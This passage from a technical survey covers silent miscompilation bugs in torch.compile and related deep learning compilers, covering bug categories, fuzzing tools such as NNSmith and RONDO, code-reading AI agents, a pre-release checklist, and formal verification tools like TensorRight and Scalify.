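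In another case, the compiled model returns correct outputs but computes no parameter gradients. Every PyTorch parameter has a flag that records whether training needs its gradient. The program first calls the model with this flag off, and the compiler keeps code that computes no parameter gradients. The program then turns the flag on, as someone might when unfreezing part of a model for fine-tuning, and calls the model again. Each parameter should now have a gradient filled with ones but has none, so an optimiser can't update it. Even a bit-for-bit comparison of the outputs would miss this error, because the forward pass is the same whether the flag is on or off.

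Shared memory can cause the same kind of failure. One program doubles x in place and returns x + y, where x and y each hold four ones. In the first call, x and y are stored separately, and the answer is 3, 3, 3, 3. In the second, they share part of their memory, so doubling x also doubles two elements of y, and the answer should be 4, 4, 3, 3. The compiled code returned 3, 3, 3, 3 both times. The input values were identical in both calls, so no check on values could have distinguished the calls.

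Some of the other cases matter directly to people who evaluate models. In one, a compiled PyTorch model kept using its old weights after the program loaded new ones. An evaluator who loaded a series of checkpoints into such a model would score the first one over and over. In a JAX case, the result depended on a cache that persists between runs. The same task returned the correct answer, 1, when the cache was empty, but returned its starting value, 10, when the cache already had entries. A fault like that may not appear when an engineer tries to reproduce it on a clean machine.

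### Breaking operators down and generating code

PyTorch has far more operators than TorchInductor can generate code for directly, so the compiler first breaks complicated operators into simpler ones. Mistakes at this step usually involve cases that whoever wrote the decomposition overlooked. Li and colleagues' example is diag_embed, which builds a matrix with a given vector along one of its diagonals. Its parameters dim1 and dim2 specify which dimensions of the output hold the matrix, and, as in Python indexing, −1 means the last one. The operator worked with ordinary settings, but the decomposition didn't allow for a negative dim1 and inserted a new dimension at position 6 instead of position 0.

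Of the 21 bugs in this group, 11 needed an unusual parameter or input. Another nine needed a particular sequence of operators, because a rewrite rule applies only where the graph contains its pattern. Li and colleagues later found a new bug of this sort in a program that adds a tensor of ones to a tensor of complex numbers. Each input was 1 + 0i, so each result should have been 2 + 0i, but the compiled program returned 2 + 1i. The rule that computes constants in advance did not account for complex numbers. Putting a 1 in the imaginary part of the constant as well as the real part would produce this output.

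*Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) gives a three-line example of a rewrite that is correct only in exact arithmetic. The program takes a softmax, adds up the probabilities and rounds the total down to a whole number. Probabilities sum to 1, so torch.compile replaces the sum with the constant 1.0. In floating point the sum can be just below 1, so the original program can return 0, while the compiled program always returns 1.

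For finite inputs, the compiled result is the answer exact arithmetic would give, although the paper describes it as wrong. Whether this is a miscompilation depends on whether the programmer wanted the exact sum or the floating-point one. The rule is harder to defend when an input is infinite or NaN. The softmax can then contain NaN, which should carry through to the sum, but the constant hides it.

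Once the graph contains only simple operators, TorchInductor turns them into Triton or C++. All 23 bugs that Li and colleagues found in this step can be triggered by compiling a single operator, given the right input. Their example is polygamma(n, x), which is the digamma function at n = 0 and its nth derivative for higher n. The n = 1 case, called trigamma, has a separate, more stable routine. The generated C++ had a special case for n = 0 but none for n = 1, so it computed trigamma with the general formula, which gave larger errors. The fix added a call to the trigamma routine.

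In exact arithmetic the general formula and the trigamma routine agree, so this bug is strictly a case of numerical divergence. The developers still treated it as a bug and fixed it. Li and colleagues attribute 13 of the 23 code-generation bugs to unstable formulas or mismatched precision. Three precision bugs elsewhere in the compiler had similar causes, including one that converted an intermediate value to fp16 and lost much of its accuracy. Five more bugs came from the settings that torch.compile passed to other tools, such as a GCC option that lets the C++ compiler rearrange floating-point arithmetic. Li and colleagues also attribute six decomposition bugs to aggressive optimisation or unstable arithmetic, which brings the total to 27, or 23% of the 116. The true share of rounding problems is probably a little lower, since some of those six changed the program's meaning.

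Two of the remaining bugs were in the Triton compiler. PyTorch's developers couldn't fix these in their own code, so they either worked around the fault or moved to a patched version of Triton.

### In-place changes to shared memory

The most common kind of silent bug, with 25 cases, involves code that changes a tensor in place. This saves memory because the program doesn't have to create a new tensor for the result, but it becomes complicated when tensors share memory. Slicing or reshaping a tensor usually gives a view, a second tensor that refers to the same numbers, so a change made through one must show up in the other.

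Graphs are easier to optimise if no operation alters its inputs. torch.compile therefore rewrites each in-place operation as one that produces a new tensor, and passes the new values on to every other tensor that shares the altered memory. PyTorch calls this functionalization. It works only if the compiler has an accurate record of which tensors share memory. That record was wrong in 17 of the 25 bugs, and the rewriting went wrong in the other eight.

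PyTorch's unfold operation, for example, returns a view of a tensor x as overlapping windows. If a program then takes the absolute value of the view in place, the negative numbers in x should become positive too, but the compiled program changed only the view.

A related bug involved expand, which makes a small tensor look like a larger one by having several positions refer to the same number. After an in-place change to the large tensor, the compiler has to recover the small one from it. It did this incorrectly and corrupted every element except the first. PyTorch's *Fix incorrect expand_inverse (#122114)* corrected the function that undoes the expansion.

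In the opposite mistake, a change reaches a tensor that it should not affect. Li and colleagues found one such case with a test generator they built from their study, and PyTorch's developers marked it as high priority. The case starts with x = (0, 1) and y = (0, 1).

1. The program doubles x, which gives (0, 2).
2. It joins x and y into c = (0, 2, 0, 1).
3. It swaps the first two entries of c, which gives (2, 0, 0, 1).
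4. It returns the first two entries of c plus x, so (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2).

The compiled program returned (4, 0), which is (2, 0) + (2, 0), as if the swap in step 3 had also swapped the entries of x. Li and colleagues describe c as a view of x and y, but joining tensors in PyTorch makes a copy, and their expected answer is right only if c is a copy. The compiler had probably stored x and the first half of c in the same place to save memory, which is safe as long as nothing writes to either one.

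These bugs occur only when an in-place operation modifies a tensor that shares memory with another. The sharing may be hard to see in the source code. For instance, it can arise inside a custom operator or through tensors held in nested lists.

### Misreading the memory layout

A tensor's numbers are stored in memory in sequence, and its strides are the number of positions to move along that sequence to reach the next row or column. A table with three rows and two columns can be stored row by row, with strides (2, 1), or column by column, with strides (1, 3). Compilers often switch between layouts because some kernels run faster on one than the other. If code reads a tensor using the strides for the wrong layout, it gets the wrong numbers.

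In Li and colleagues' example, a program uses torch.argwhere to find the positions where two grids match. Suppose they match at row 0, column 2; row 1, column 0; and row 2, column 1. argwhere stores its result column by column, so the memory holds the three row numbers followed by the three column numbers: 0, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1. To get the column numbers, the program must start at position 3, counting from zero, and read 2, 0, 1.

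The generated C++ started at position 1 and read 1, 2, 2. Position 1 is where the second column would start if the table were stored row by row. The code then moved one place at a time, which is right only for a table stored column by column. The code never left the tensor's memory, so the program didn't crash and went on to write values into the wrong places.

Eight of the 14 layout bugs arose because the compiler changed a layout without checking that the next operator could accept it. In the other six, the compiler did not track the layout correctly. The first kind occurs, for example, with custom Triton kernels, because the compiler may have no information about the layout the kernel's author assumed.

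### From fixed graphs to running Python

Earlier deep learning compilers avoided many of these problems because they started from a finished graph. A 2021 study examined bugs in three of them: TVM, Facebook's Glow and Intel's nGraph. Li and colleagues report that wrong outputs accounted for 151 of 575 bugs, or 26.3%. Yuan and colleagues note that early studies of such compilers identified tensor types as a major source of bugs, for example when an operation received an unexpected number format or shape.

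A finished graph has no Python objects that change between calls, and usually little shared memory that the program can alter. torch.compile starts from a running program, so it has to determine which parts belong in the graph, when it can reuse the graph, and which tensors overlap in memory. The 23 graph-related bugs and 25 in-place bugs, together 41% of the 116, come mostly from this extra work. The other kinds are similar to bugs in TVM.

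It is less clear whether silent errors have also become more common. PyTorch's developers marked 296 reports as high priority in the year to April 2025. Of these, 138 concerned torch.compile, and 57 of the 138, or 41.3%, were about silent wrong outputs. Crashes were only slightly more common. Li and colleagues contrast this figure with the 26.3% from 2021, but the 2021 sample includes bugs of every priority, not just urgent ones. Their own search, which allows a closer comparison, yielded 1,582 reports of torch.compile bugs, of which 253, or 16%, described wrong outputs, a lower share than in 2021. The share among high-priority reports is probably larger because developers treat silent errors as especially urgent, not because torch.compile produces an unusual number of them.

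### How the samples are biased

All of these counts include only bugs that someone noticed and reported. Crashes are hard to miss, but people notice a wrong output only if they compare it with a correct one, which Yuan and colleagues give as one reason crashes dominate their sample. Someone whose model trains badly may also never suspect the compiler, and Li and colleagues' search would have missed any report that didn't mention torch.compile.

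The samples also favour bugs that developers could understand. Li and colleagues kept only closed reports with a confirmed cause, and Yuan and colleagues required a linked fix. This excluded faults that nobody could reproduce or explain, which may include many that depend on earlier calls or on particular hardware. Current releases should contain few, if any, of the 116 bugs, since developers have fixed or worked around them. Users therefore can't infer from the shares how likely a given model is to be miscompiled today.

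*Understanding Compiler Bugs in Real Development*, a study of compilers in general, warns that researchers and compiler developers also file bug reports, which can distort the distribution. The study instead searched the notes that programmers attach to their code changes and found 644 changes that linked to a compiler bug. None of the studies discussed here gives a similar count for torch.compile alone.

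Many automated testing tools generate small graphs of tensor operations with odd inputs, which could skew which bugs they find. The tool in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* found 25 bugs in TVM, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, ten of them miscompilations. All nine PyTorch bugs that developers had traced to a component were in TorchInductor. Yuan and colleagues found all of theirs in TorchDynamo because they had selected reports labelled as TorchDynamo problems. Neither result shows which component has more bugs.

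Search terms have a similar effect on the count of stateful bugs. Ge and colleagues searched for words such as "guard", "cache", "stale" and "second call", which people tend to use once they already suspect an earlier call. Someone who saw only that the fifth answer was wrong might have used other words, so the search could have missed their report.

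## Finding miscompilations by testing

Testers can look for silent miscompilations instead of waiting for users to report them. Their main tool is the fuzzer, a program that generates random test cases and runs them to look for failures. Fuzzers for deep learning compilers generate thousands of small models and rely mostly on differential testing, running the same model in two ways and treating a difference between the results as a possible bug.

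### One test from start to finish

NNSmith (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) is a fuzzer that several later ones build on. It starts by generating a valid model, because a compiler rejects an invalid one before any optimisation runs. For example, a matrix multiplication is only valid if the inner dimensions of its inputs match. NNSmith has a short handwritten specification for each operator, covering the inputs it accepts and the shape it returns. The fuzzer adds one operator at a time and uses a constraint solver to check that each one fits.

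The solver tends to pick the smallest size allowed, so most dimensions would be 1, which can hide bugs. One TVM bug, for example, appeared when a model added a tensor of shape (1, 1, 48) to the output of a convolution, but not when the added tensor had shape (1, 1, 1). NNSmith therefore adds constraints that put sizes in randomly chosen ranges, such as 2 to 3 or 4 to 7.

The fuzzer also needs inputs and weights that don't produce infinity or NaN. With random values, 56.8% of NNSmith's 20-operator models produced one or the other somewhere. Infinity can hide a bug. If the output of a miscompiled convolution is raised to a very large power, the correct and miscompiled versions both return infinity, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. NaN can cause a false alarm. When its input contains NaN, argmax still returns an ordinary-looking position, and two correct implementations may return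 different positions. Infinity and NaN could account for up to 41% of the bug reports from earlier tools.

NNSmith looks for the first operator that produces infinity or NaN and uses gradients to move the inputs back into that operator's valid range. For a square root, it would push negative inputs up towards zero. On ten-operator models, this succeeded 98% of the time and took 3.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 83 milliseconds to generate the model. But NNSmith can't find bugs that appear only with infinity or NaN, such as the rewrite rule that replaces the sum of a softmax with 1 even when the softmax contains NaN.

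The fuzzer then runs the model in PyTorch and in the compiler under test, and compares the outputs. If they differ, it compiles the model again with optimisation turned off. If the two compiled versions give different outputs, that points to an optimisation as the cause. If their outputs match each other but not PyTorch's, the fault probably arose earlier, for example when PyTorch exported the model to the ONNX format.

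Some disagreements are false alarms that no reasonable tolerance would remove. The sigmoid function maps every number to a value from 0 to 1. For a large input, one correct version may return exactly 1 and another may return slightly less. If the next operator rounds down, the outputs are 1 and 0. Liu and colleagues filter out such patterns and set a high tolerance.

A high tolerance also lets real faults through. *NeuRI* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), whose fuzzer extends NNSmith, allows an absolute error of 0.001 and a relative error of 1%. It reports no false alarms from accumulated rounding in its five-operator models. But the invented miscompilation that divides by 127 instead of 128 would pass, because it changes every mean by only 0.8%.

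Before reporting a failure, testers shrink the model that triggers it. They remove part of the model, run the test again, and keep the smaller version if it still fails. They also need to recognise duplicates, because a fuzzer can trigger the same bug hundreds of times. In *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) group crashes by error message. For wrong outputs, they find the smallest set of optimisations that must be on for the failure to appear, and treat two failures with the same set as one bug.

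In seven months, NNSmith found 72 bugs in TVM, ONNX Runtime, NVIDIA's TensorRT and PyTorch's exporter, and developers confirmed 58 of them. Only 17 of the 72 gave wrong outputs, while the other 55 were crashes. One of the silent bugs was a rewrite rule in TVM:

⌊(x mod y) / i⌋ × i mod z  →  (x mod y) mod z

The rule removes the steps that divide by i, round down and multiply by i again, but these steps can change the value. With x = 7, y = 10, i = 2 and z = 5, the original expression gives 6 mod 5 = 1 and the replacement gives 7 mod 5 = 2.

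### Where the test models come from

Writing specifications by hand limits which operators a fuzzer can test. After a year of development, NNSmith supported about 60 operators, while PyTorch has more than 2,000 functions. NeuRI works out the rules itself. It records the calls that PyTorch's own tests make, then changes the sizes and settings slightly to see which calls still work. From these examples it searches for short formulas that fit every record. For average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image by its mean, the rule for the output height is

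output = ⌊(height + 2 × padding − window) / stride + 1⌋

so an image 3 pixels high with a window of 2, a stride of 1 and no padding gives an output 2 pixels high. If NeuRI can't find a rule for an operator, it can still insert a recorded call exactly as it was, wherever the shapes happen to match. It found 100 new bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow in four months, and developers confirmed or fixed 81.

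Opera, the tool in *A Tale of Two DL Cities* (2024), extracts operator calls from the existing tests of deep learning libraries and turns each one into a model with a single operator, rather than generating models from rules. This suits its target, the stage at which a compiler loads a model and translates each operator, but a single operator can't trigger a rewrite rule that needs a combination of them. According to Liu and colleagues, 86% of the faults that NNSmith found in the compilers' transformation stage needed more than one operator.

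Random graphs seldom contain the combination that triggers a given optimisation. In *WhiteFox* (2023), a language model reads an optimisation's source code, works out what kind of model would trigger it, and writes such models. WhiteFox exercised 2.5 times as many optimisations as earlier fuzzers and found 101 bugs in TorchInductor, XLA and TensorFlow Lite, 92 of them confirmed as new. DeepConstr also uses a language model, but to improve the rules for valid inputs. According to *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026), it finds and loosens constraints that are stricter than necessary, so the fuzzer can try inputs it would otherwise rule out.

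Shen and colleagues argue that these patterns are hard to learn from compiler source code. When they adapted WhiteFox to TVM and ONNX Runtime, more than half of its tests were invalid. For an optimisation that needs an in-place operation, it generated t2 = t1 + t1, which creates a new tensor. Their tool, OATest, takes the patterns from tests that the compiler's developers wrote for each optimisation. It extracts the relevant part of the test's graph and inserts it into a random graph from NNSmith, adding padding, reshaping or type conversion where the two don't fit.

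Combining a developers' test with a random graph can expose a fault that the test missed. For example, one TVM optimisation crashed only when a memory-allocation operator appeared inside a particular kind of block. The operator came from the developers' test and the block from the random graph, so neither would have triggered the crash alone.

In 12-hour runs, repeated five times on each compiler, OATest found 42 bugs, NNSmith 5 and WhiteFox 4. These totals are weak evidence of how well the tools find silent errors. In a separate two-week search, OATest found 56 new bugs. Developers confirmed 42 of them, and 36 of those 42 were crashes.

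All of these tools were built to vary tensor operations. *TorchProbe* (2023) instead varies the Python code around those operations. It rewrites test programs to use dynamic language features without changing what they compute. In one month it found 17 bugs in PyTorch and three in Triton, including one that made Triton evaluate `True < False` as true.

### Five tools on 77 known bugs

The number of new bugs a tool finds doesn't show how many it missed. To measure that, Li and colleagues tested NNSmith, NeuRI, Opera, WhiteFox and DeepConstr on silent torch.compile bugs that developers had already fixed. Of the 116 bugs in their study, 77 had an identifiable fix and could be reproduced on a public release with an ordinary CPU or GPU. They ran the tools on PyTorch 2.0 to 2.7 and counted a bug as found if one of a tool's tests failed just before the fix and passed just after it.

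Together, the five tools found 26 of the 77 bugs. NeuRI and WhiteFox found 12 each, DeepConstr 6, and Opera and NNSmith 4 each. Each tool found at least one bug that the other four missed, so running several is worthwhile.

| Group | Known bugs | Found by any tool | What the missed bugs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 15 | 0 | Repeated calls, Python logic, or a changed execution context |
| Operator | 33 | 17 | Mostly one operator with a boundary or extreme input |
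| Memory | 22 | 6 | Unusual views of a tensor, or particular layout changes |
| Other | 7 | 3 | Varies |

(Li and colleagues also give the number of operator bugs found as 16, but only 17 fits their totals.)

The tools missed all 15 graph-related bugs. The usual test, which compiles a model, runs it once and compares the outputs, could not catch four of them. The model with the outdated counter, for example, first produced a wrong output on the fifth call. The other 11 bugs depended on features that the generated models rarely contain. Six involved operations that aren't tensor arithmetic, and five involved a change to the execution context, such as the dispatch mode that turns additions into multiplications.

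The tools usually missed operator bugs because they didn't try the right inputs. Thirteen of the 16 missed bugs involved a single operator that at least one tool already supported. The polygamma bug, for instance, appears only when n = 1. Of the 17 operator bugs the tools found, 14 also involved a single operator. The other three depended on a particular sequence of operators. Only WhiteFox found them, so reading the optimiser's code seems to help with that kind of bug.

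The memory results are similar. The tools could generate almost all the in-place operations involved, but they mostly applied them to simple views made by slicing or reshaping, which exposed four of the 15 in-place bugs. The other 11 needed less common views, such as the overlapping windows that `unfold` creates, or tensors inside nested lists.

The 34% success rate is a rough figure. Li and colleagues ran each tool with its default settings but reused existing tests for WhiteFox and Opera, so they did not put equal effort into each tool. Some of the 77 bugs may also be in PyTorch's tracker because the developers of NeuRI or WhiteFox reported them, which would make those tools look better. These problems are less likely to explain why the tools found none of the graph-related bugs, since that failure follows from how the tools work.

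### Generating tests from past bugs

Li and colleagues built AlignGuard to fill some of these gaps. For each of the 116 bugs, a language model (GPT-4o) reads the report, the fix and the category the researchers assigned, then writes rules with a condition and an action, such as "if the model contains a view of a tensor, modify that view in place". A smaller model applies the rules to 341 working tests from PyTorch's test suite, and assert_close compares the eager and compiled results.

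AlignGuard found 23 new silent bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them, marked 14 as high priority and had fixed 10 when the study appeared. Twelve of the 23 were related to memory, seven to operators and one to precision. The number of memory bugs suggests that developers had fixed individual cases of mishandled shared memory without removing the general weakness.

Only three were graph-related. In all three, the compiled model drew its random numbers from a different generator than the eager model did. In one, this happened only if the input had more than 16 elements and wasn't stored contiguously in memory, so a test on a small or contiguous tensor would have passed.

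The researchers removed false alarms and duplicates by hand but don't report how many there were, so a team can't easily estimate how much work using AlignGuard would involve. They also didn't run AlignGuard on the 77 known bugs, which would have been a poor test anyway because its rules come from those bugs.

### Testing a sequence of calls

Ge and colleagues studied 26 reports of stateful bugs, then built RONDO, which tests a model together with a sequence of calls. Between calls, it can change an input's shape, number format or memory layout, update a weight, switch between training and evaluation, or repeat an earlier call. It also tries negative zero, as well as the NaN and infinity that NNSmith avoids. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so RONDO favours those that lead to compiler behaviour its earlier tests rarely triggered, such as reusing code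 after a weight has changed.

RONDO runs each sequence three ways: without compilation, compiled with the compiler's stored state cleared before every call, and compiled with that state kept. Ge and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns w × x, where w starts at 2. In the example, the compiler wrongly stores the value of w in the compiled code.

| Step | Uncompiled | Compiled, state cleared | Compiled, state kept |
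|---|---|---|---|
| Call with x = 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Call with x = 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Set w to 4 | | | |
| Call with x = 3 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

The last row suggests that the compiler reused outdated code. If both compiled versions had returned 6, the fault would more likely be in how the compiler handles that call in isolation.

To confirm the bug, RONDO replays the sequence until w is 4 and then makes the last call twice, once with the compiler's state kept and once with it cleared. The weight and the input are the same both times, so the difference in output must come from the stored state.

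Shortening a failing sequence of calls needs similar care. RONDO can drop the call with x = 5, because the failure remains. If it dropped the first call, the compiler would first compile the model with w = 4 and return the correct answer. If it dropped the change to w, the output 6 would be correct. RONDO therefore accepts a shorter sequence only if it still shows the same symptom and depends on the compiler's state. It shortened 44 of 117 sequences, from an average of about 22 calls to fewer than two.

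The 117 sequences correspond to 117 bugs that RONDO found in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MindSpore. Thirty-five were stateful, 22 of them in PyTorch. The other 82 include crashes and missing input checks as well as wrong numbers, so not all 117 are miscompilations. Ge and colleagues reported 39 of the bugs to developers, who confirmed 35, including 16 of the 18 stateful bugs reported. Only the researchers themselves have judged the 78 unreported cases to be bugs.

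They also evaluated RONDO on 50,074 labelled test cases. It raised 543 alarms, of which 539 were correct, a precision of 99.26%. Each alarm flags one test case, so a single fault may account for many alarms. Precision also does not measure how many faults RONDO missed.

In the same experiment, looking only for crashes caught 31 faulty cases. Comparing numbers between the uncompiled run and the compiled run that kept its state raised this to 354, and adding the run with cleared state raised it only to 382. That third run is more useful for diagnosing a fault than for noticing it. Checking shapes, number formats, special values and the model's stored state brought the total to 487. The last 52 came from checking properties that should hold whatever the reference run returns, such as mathematical limits on a result.

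### Agents that read compiler code

AI agents can look for bugs without running anything. Justin Lebar's *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (2026) compared this approach with fuzzing on ptxas, NVIDIA's closed-source low-level compiler, and on the parts of LLVM, an open-source compiler framework, that generate code for AMD GPUs and x86 CPUs. These compilers produce the final machine code. Models compiled with PyTorch often pass through them, so a fault there can corrupt a model even if TorchInductor's output is correct.

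Lebar first had a language model write a fuzzer for ptxas, without looking at the code himself. The model chose which instructions to test, shrank each failing program, and changed the fuzzer after each discovery so that it wouldn't keep finding the same bug. After three days he had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and a week later he had about 80, though some probably share a cause. A fuzzer for AMD's part of LLVM found bugs at roughly the same rate. In January, he had spent a few weeks testing LLVM with an older model and found five bugs.

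When the fuzzers slowed down, he asked Claude to run 50 agents at a time that looked for bugs just by reading LLVM's source code. They reported a bug every four minutes in the AMD code and almost two a minute in the x86 code. In one afternoon he spent more than $10,000 and collected hundreds of plausible bugs. A few days of running the fuzzers with the same pay-per-use model had cost about $1,000.

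The fuzzer's findings are more certain than the agents'. Each of the fuzzer's bugs comes with a program that gives the wrong result, so anyone can check it. The agents relied on their own reading of the code, and Lebar says they were sometimes wrong. He had examined only about 30 of their reports when he wrote, and found them less serious on average than the fuzzer's bugs. But one of the 30 was a fault he calls "extremely frightening". LLVM could split an atomic store, a write to memory that other threads must never see half finished, into two ordinary writes. He estimates that this would corrupt data 1% of the time and otherwise do no harm. A fuzzer would probably have missed it, because the result depends on the exact timing of several threads.

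The day after the article appeared, Anthropic released a newer model and a new working mode for its coding agent. Lebar added on 1 June that together they were much better at filtering out minor bugs. He put the cost per bug of medium or high severity at perhaps a fifth of what it had been, "with very large error bars". Someone still has to check each report, but an agent can do much of that work if it must also write a small program that fails, so that developers can reproduce the suspected bug. For a timing fault like the one above, writing that program may be the hardest part.

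### Before each release

A team that deploys one model can focus its tests on that model and on the conditions that the fuzzers tend to miss, instead of testing the whole compiler.

1. Run the model both eagerly and compiled, on the same GPU type, software versions and compiler settings as in production. Use saved requests, and add awkward ones: a batch of one, the shortest and longest inputs, zeros, and very large values.
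2. Compare shapes, number formats and all the logits as well as the final answers. If the team will train the compiled model, compare gradients and updated weights too.
3. Make a realistic series of calls in one process. Change the batch size, load new weights, switch between training and evaluation, and then repeat the first request. Compare the last result with one from a new process that has the same weights and an empty compilation cache.
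4. If the results disagree, repeat both runs to rule out randomness. Then try the debugging backend that captures the graph but skips TorchInductor. If the disagreement remains, the fault probably arose during or soon after capture, though this backend can also round differently.
5. Save a small version of every real failure and run it again after each upgrade of PyTorch, Triton or the GPU driver.

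The third step takes little effort and checks for a kind of bug that all five tools in Li and colleagues' comparison would miss, because they run each model only once. A team with more time can ask an agent to write more tests for the model's custom kernels, in-place operations and Python logic, and keep only the tests that fail reproducibly.

A model that passes all these tests may still contain a miscompilation. If 10,000 saved requests produce no wrong answers, the error rate on similar requests could still be as high as 0.03% (300 per million), at 95% confidence. The test gives no such limit for requests unlike the saved ones. It also doesn't cover a different GPU, where autotuning may choose other kernels, or faults that eager execution shares.

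Passing a general fuzzer's tests is even weaker evidence, because a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it never runs. When Ge and colleagues ran 600 test cases with each of several tools, RONDO reached the most code, at only 14.94% of the Python lines in PyTorch's compiler. NNSmith, OATest and AlignGuard each reached about 14%. Some of the remaining lines serve hardware or settings that a given team never uses.

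## Proving that optimisations preserve meaning

A proof can cover every input, not just the ones a test runs, as long as its mathematical model matches the real program. Researchers have tried to prove three things about deep learning compilers.

- **A rewrite rule is sound.** Wherever the rule applies, the new piece of graph computes the same function as the old one. Developers prove this once, before they compile any model.
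- **One compilation preserved its input.** A checker compares the program before and after compilation, without proving anything about the compiler itself. Compiler researchers call this translation validation.
- **Two kernels are equivalent.** A checker compares two routines, such as a plain kernel and a fast one, wherever they came from.

NNSmith found a faulty TVM rule that turned a result of 1 into 2. Anyone who tried to prove that rule sound would have failed and discovered the mistake before release. Translation validation would have caught it only when somebody compiled a model that triggered it, but it can also catch cases where the compiler applies a sound rule in the wrong place.

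### Rewrite rules for tensors of any shape

XLA's algebraic simplifier contains 175 rewrite rules. Most of them should hold for tensors of any size and any rank (number of dimensions). *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a made-up rule to show why a proof for one rank isn't enough.

The left side of the rule keeps the first half of the tensor along each dimension. The right side keeps every second element along each dimension. Both sides then set to zero every element whose indices are all at least 1, counting from 0. For the vector (1, 2, 3, 4), the left side gives (1, 2) and then (1, 0), while the right side gives (1, 3) and then (1, 0), so they agree. For a 4 × 4 matrix that holds the numbers 1 to 16 row by row, they don't:

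| Step | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| After slicing | rows (1, 2) and (5, 6) | rows (1, 3) and (9, 11) |
| After zeroing | rows (1, 2) and (5, 0) | rows (1, 3) and (9, 0) |

In the vector, zeroing removes every difference between the two sides, but in the matrix it removes only the bottom-right corner. TensorRight rules out such mismatches in four steps.

A developer writes both sides of a rewrite rule, and any precondition, in a small language whose operators closely follow XLA's. For example, one XLA rule replaces a slice given by a start and a length with a slice given by a start, an end and a step. Its precondition is that the starts match, end minus start equals the length, and the step is 1.

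The language describes a tensor by grouping axes (dimensions) that play the same role. In a matrix multiplication, the axes summed over form one group and the batch axes form another. A group can stand for any number of axes, so one description covers tensors of every rank.

TensorRight then computes a bound on how many axes per group it has to check. Suppose the slice-and-zero rule fails on a three-dimensional tensor at output position (0, 0, 1), where the left side returns input element (0, 0, 1) and the right side returns (0, 0, 2). A two-dimensional tensor can show the same failure if it keeps one axis with index 0, so that the element isn't zeroed, and the last axis, where the two input positions differ. With only one axis, the failure disappears because either the element is zeroed or the two positions are the same.

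In general, each condition in the rule may require one axis, and so may each pair of different positions that the rule reads from the same input tensor. For a given group, this gives

bound = c + the sum of n(n − 1)/2 over the input tensors

where c is the number of conditions and n is the number of different positions read from a tensor. The bound is never less than 1. The slice-and-zero rule has one condition and reads two positions, so its bound is 1 + 1 = 2. Arora and colleagues prove that a rule which holds at every rank up to its bounds holds at all ranks.

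For each rank within the bound, TensorRight sends formulas to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied. In these formulas, sizes are unknown whole numbers and each tensor is an unknown function from positions to values. The solver looks for a case that meets the rule's precondition but gives the two sides different shapes or values. If none exists, the rule is proved for that rank. Sums are harder because their length is unknown. TensorRight usually shows that both sides add up the same values by pairing them off, using a pairing that the user has to suggest.

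Arora and colleagues could express 121 of the 175 rules in TensorRight and proved 115 of them, 108 in under a second each. Of the six they couldn't prove, the proofs of three timed out and the other three needed facts about sums that TensorRight lacks, so these failures don't show that any rule is wrong. Of the 54 rules they couldn't express, 29 contain operations such as reshape and bitcast, which depend on how a tensor's elements are laid out.

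Two earlier systems, TASO and PET, could handle far fewer rules. TASO could express 14 of the 175 rules and verify 6. It derives rules from axioms, which its developers had verified only on small tensors of fixed size. PET could express 18 and verify 16. It runs tests at selected positions, which give a statistical guarantee for linear expressions. Neither system supports preconditions, which 61 of the rules have. The comparison favours TensorRight because its language was designed around XLA's operators.

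TensorRight reports no wrong rule in XLA, but it showed that one rule was stricter than necessary. The rule folds padding into a convolution, and its developers had excluded padding between elements with the comment "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved that a version allowing this padding is also correct.

Each proof covers a rule as rewritten in TensorRight's language, so the C++ code in XLA that finds the pattern in a graph and replaces it could still contain a mistake. Other projects rely on unproved rules. Jain, Pardeshi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions*, describe a generator of "sound" compiler backends that takes all of XLA's rules as axioms, including the 60 or so that TensorRight hasn't proved. *Prism* (2026), which searches for faster versions of tensor programs, relies on about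 70 axioms that its developers reviewed by hand. They also ran random tests on every kernel it generated, and all passed.

### Checking one model split across many chips

Translation validation of tensor programs has made the most progress on distributed models. When a model is too large for one chip, software splits its tensors across several chips and inserts communication steps, and a mistake in either can silently change the result. For example, the dot product of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8) is 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. If two chips each compute half, one gets 17 and the other 53. An all-reduce step must then add these and give both chips the total. If that step is missing, each chip continues with only its partial sum.

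*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that compares the graph for a single device with the distributed one. Scalify places both graphs in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. It also records how each distributed tensor relates to the original. In the example, it would mark 17 and 53 as partial sums, and only an all-reduce would remove the mark. If the two final outputs are in the same group, the graphs match. If not, Scalify reports the first operations whose inputs matched but whose outputs didn't, with the line of source code.

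Unlike TensorRight, Scalify handles many reshapes. This matters because two tensors can have the same shape but hold their values in a different order. A 2 × 3 table with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) becomes (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) when reshaped to 3 × 2, but (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6) when transposed. In Amazon's Transformers NeuronX, a reshape put two dimensions in the wrong order, causing a bug that needed a transpose to correct. Scalify tracks which original dimensions each new one came from, but only for reshapes that merge or split whole dimensions.

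Zulkifli and colleagues used their tool, Scalify, to verify the inference graph of Llama-3.1-405B, which has 126 layers, in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core processor. Scalify reuses its results when layers repeat, and tensor size doesn't affect the time it takes. They report that TrainVerify, an earlier checker that translates the calculation into solver formulas element by element, takes days on this model. Scalify also found five new bugs in Amazon's frameworks and detected 17 of 19 known ones.

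When Scalify reports that two graphs match, that result is only as reliable as the tool's 25 general rules, which the researchers wrote by hand. A reported mismatch may be a false alarm, because the tool can miss a valid way of relating the graphs.

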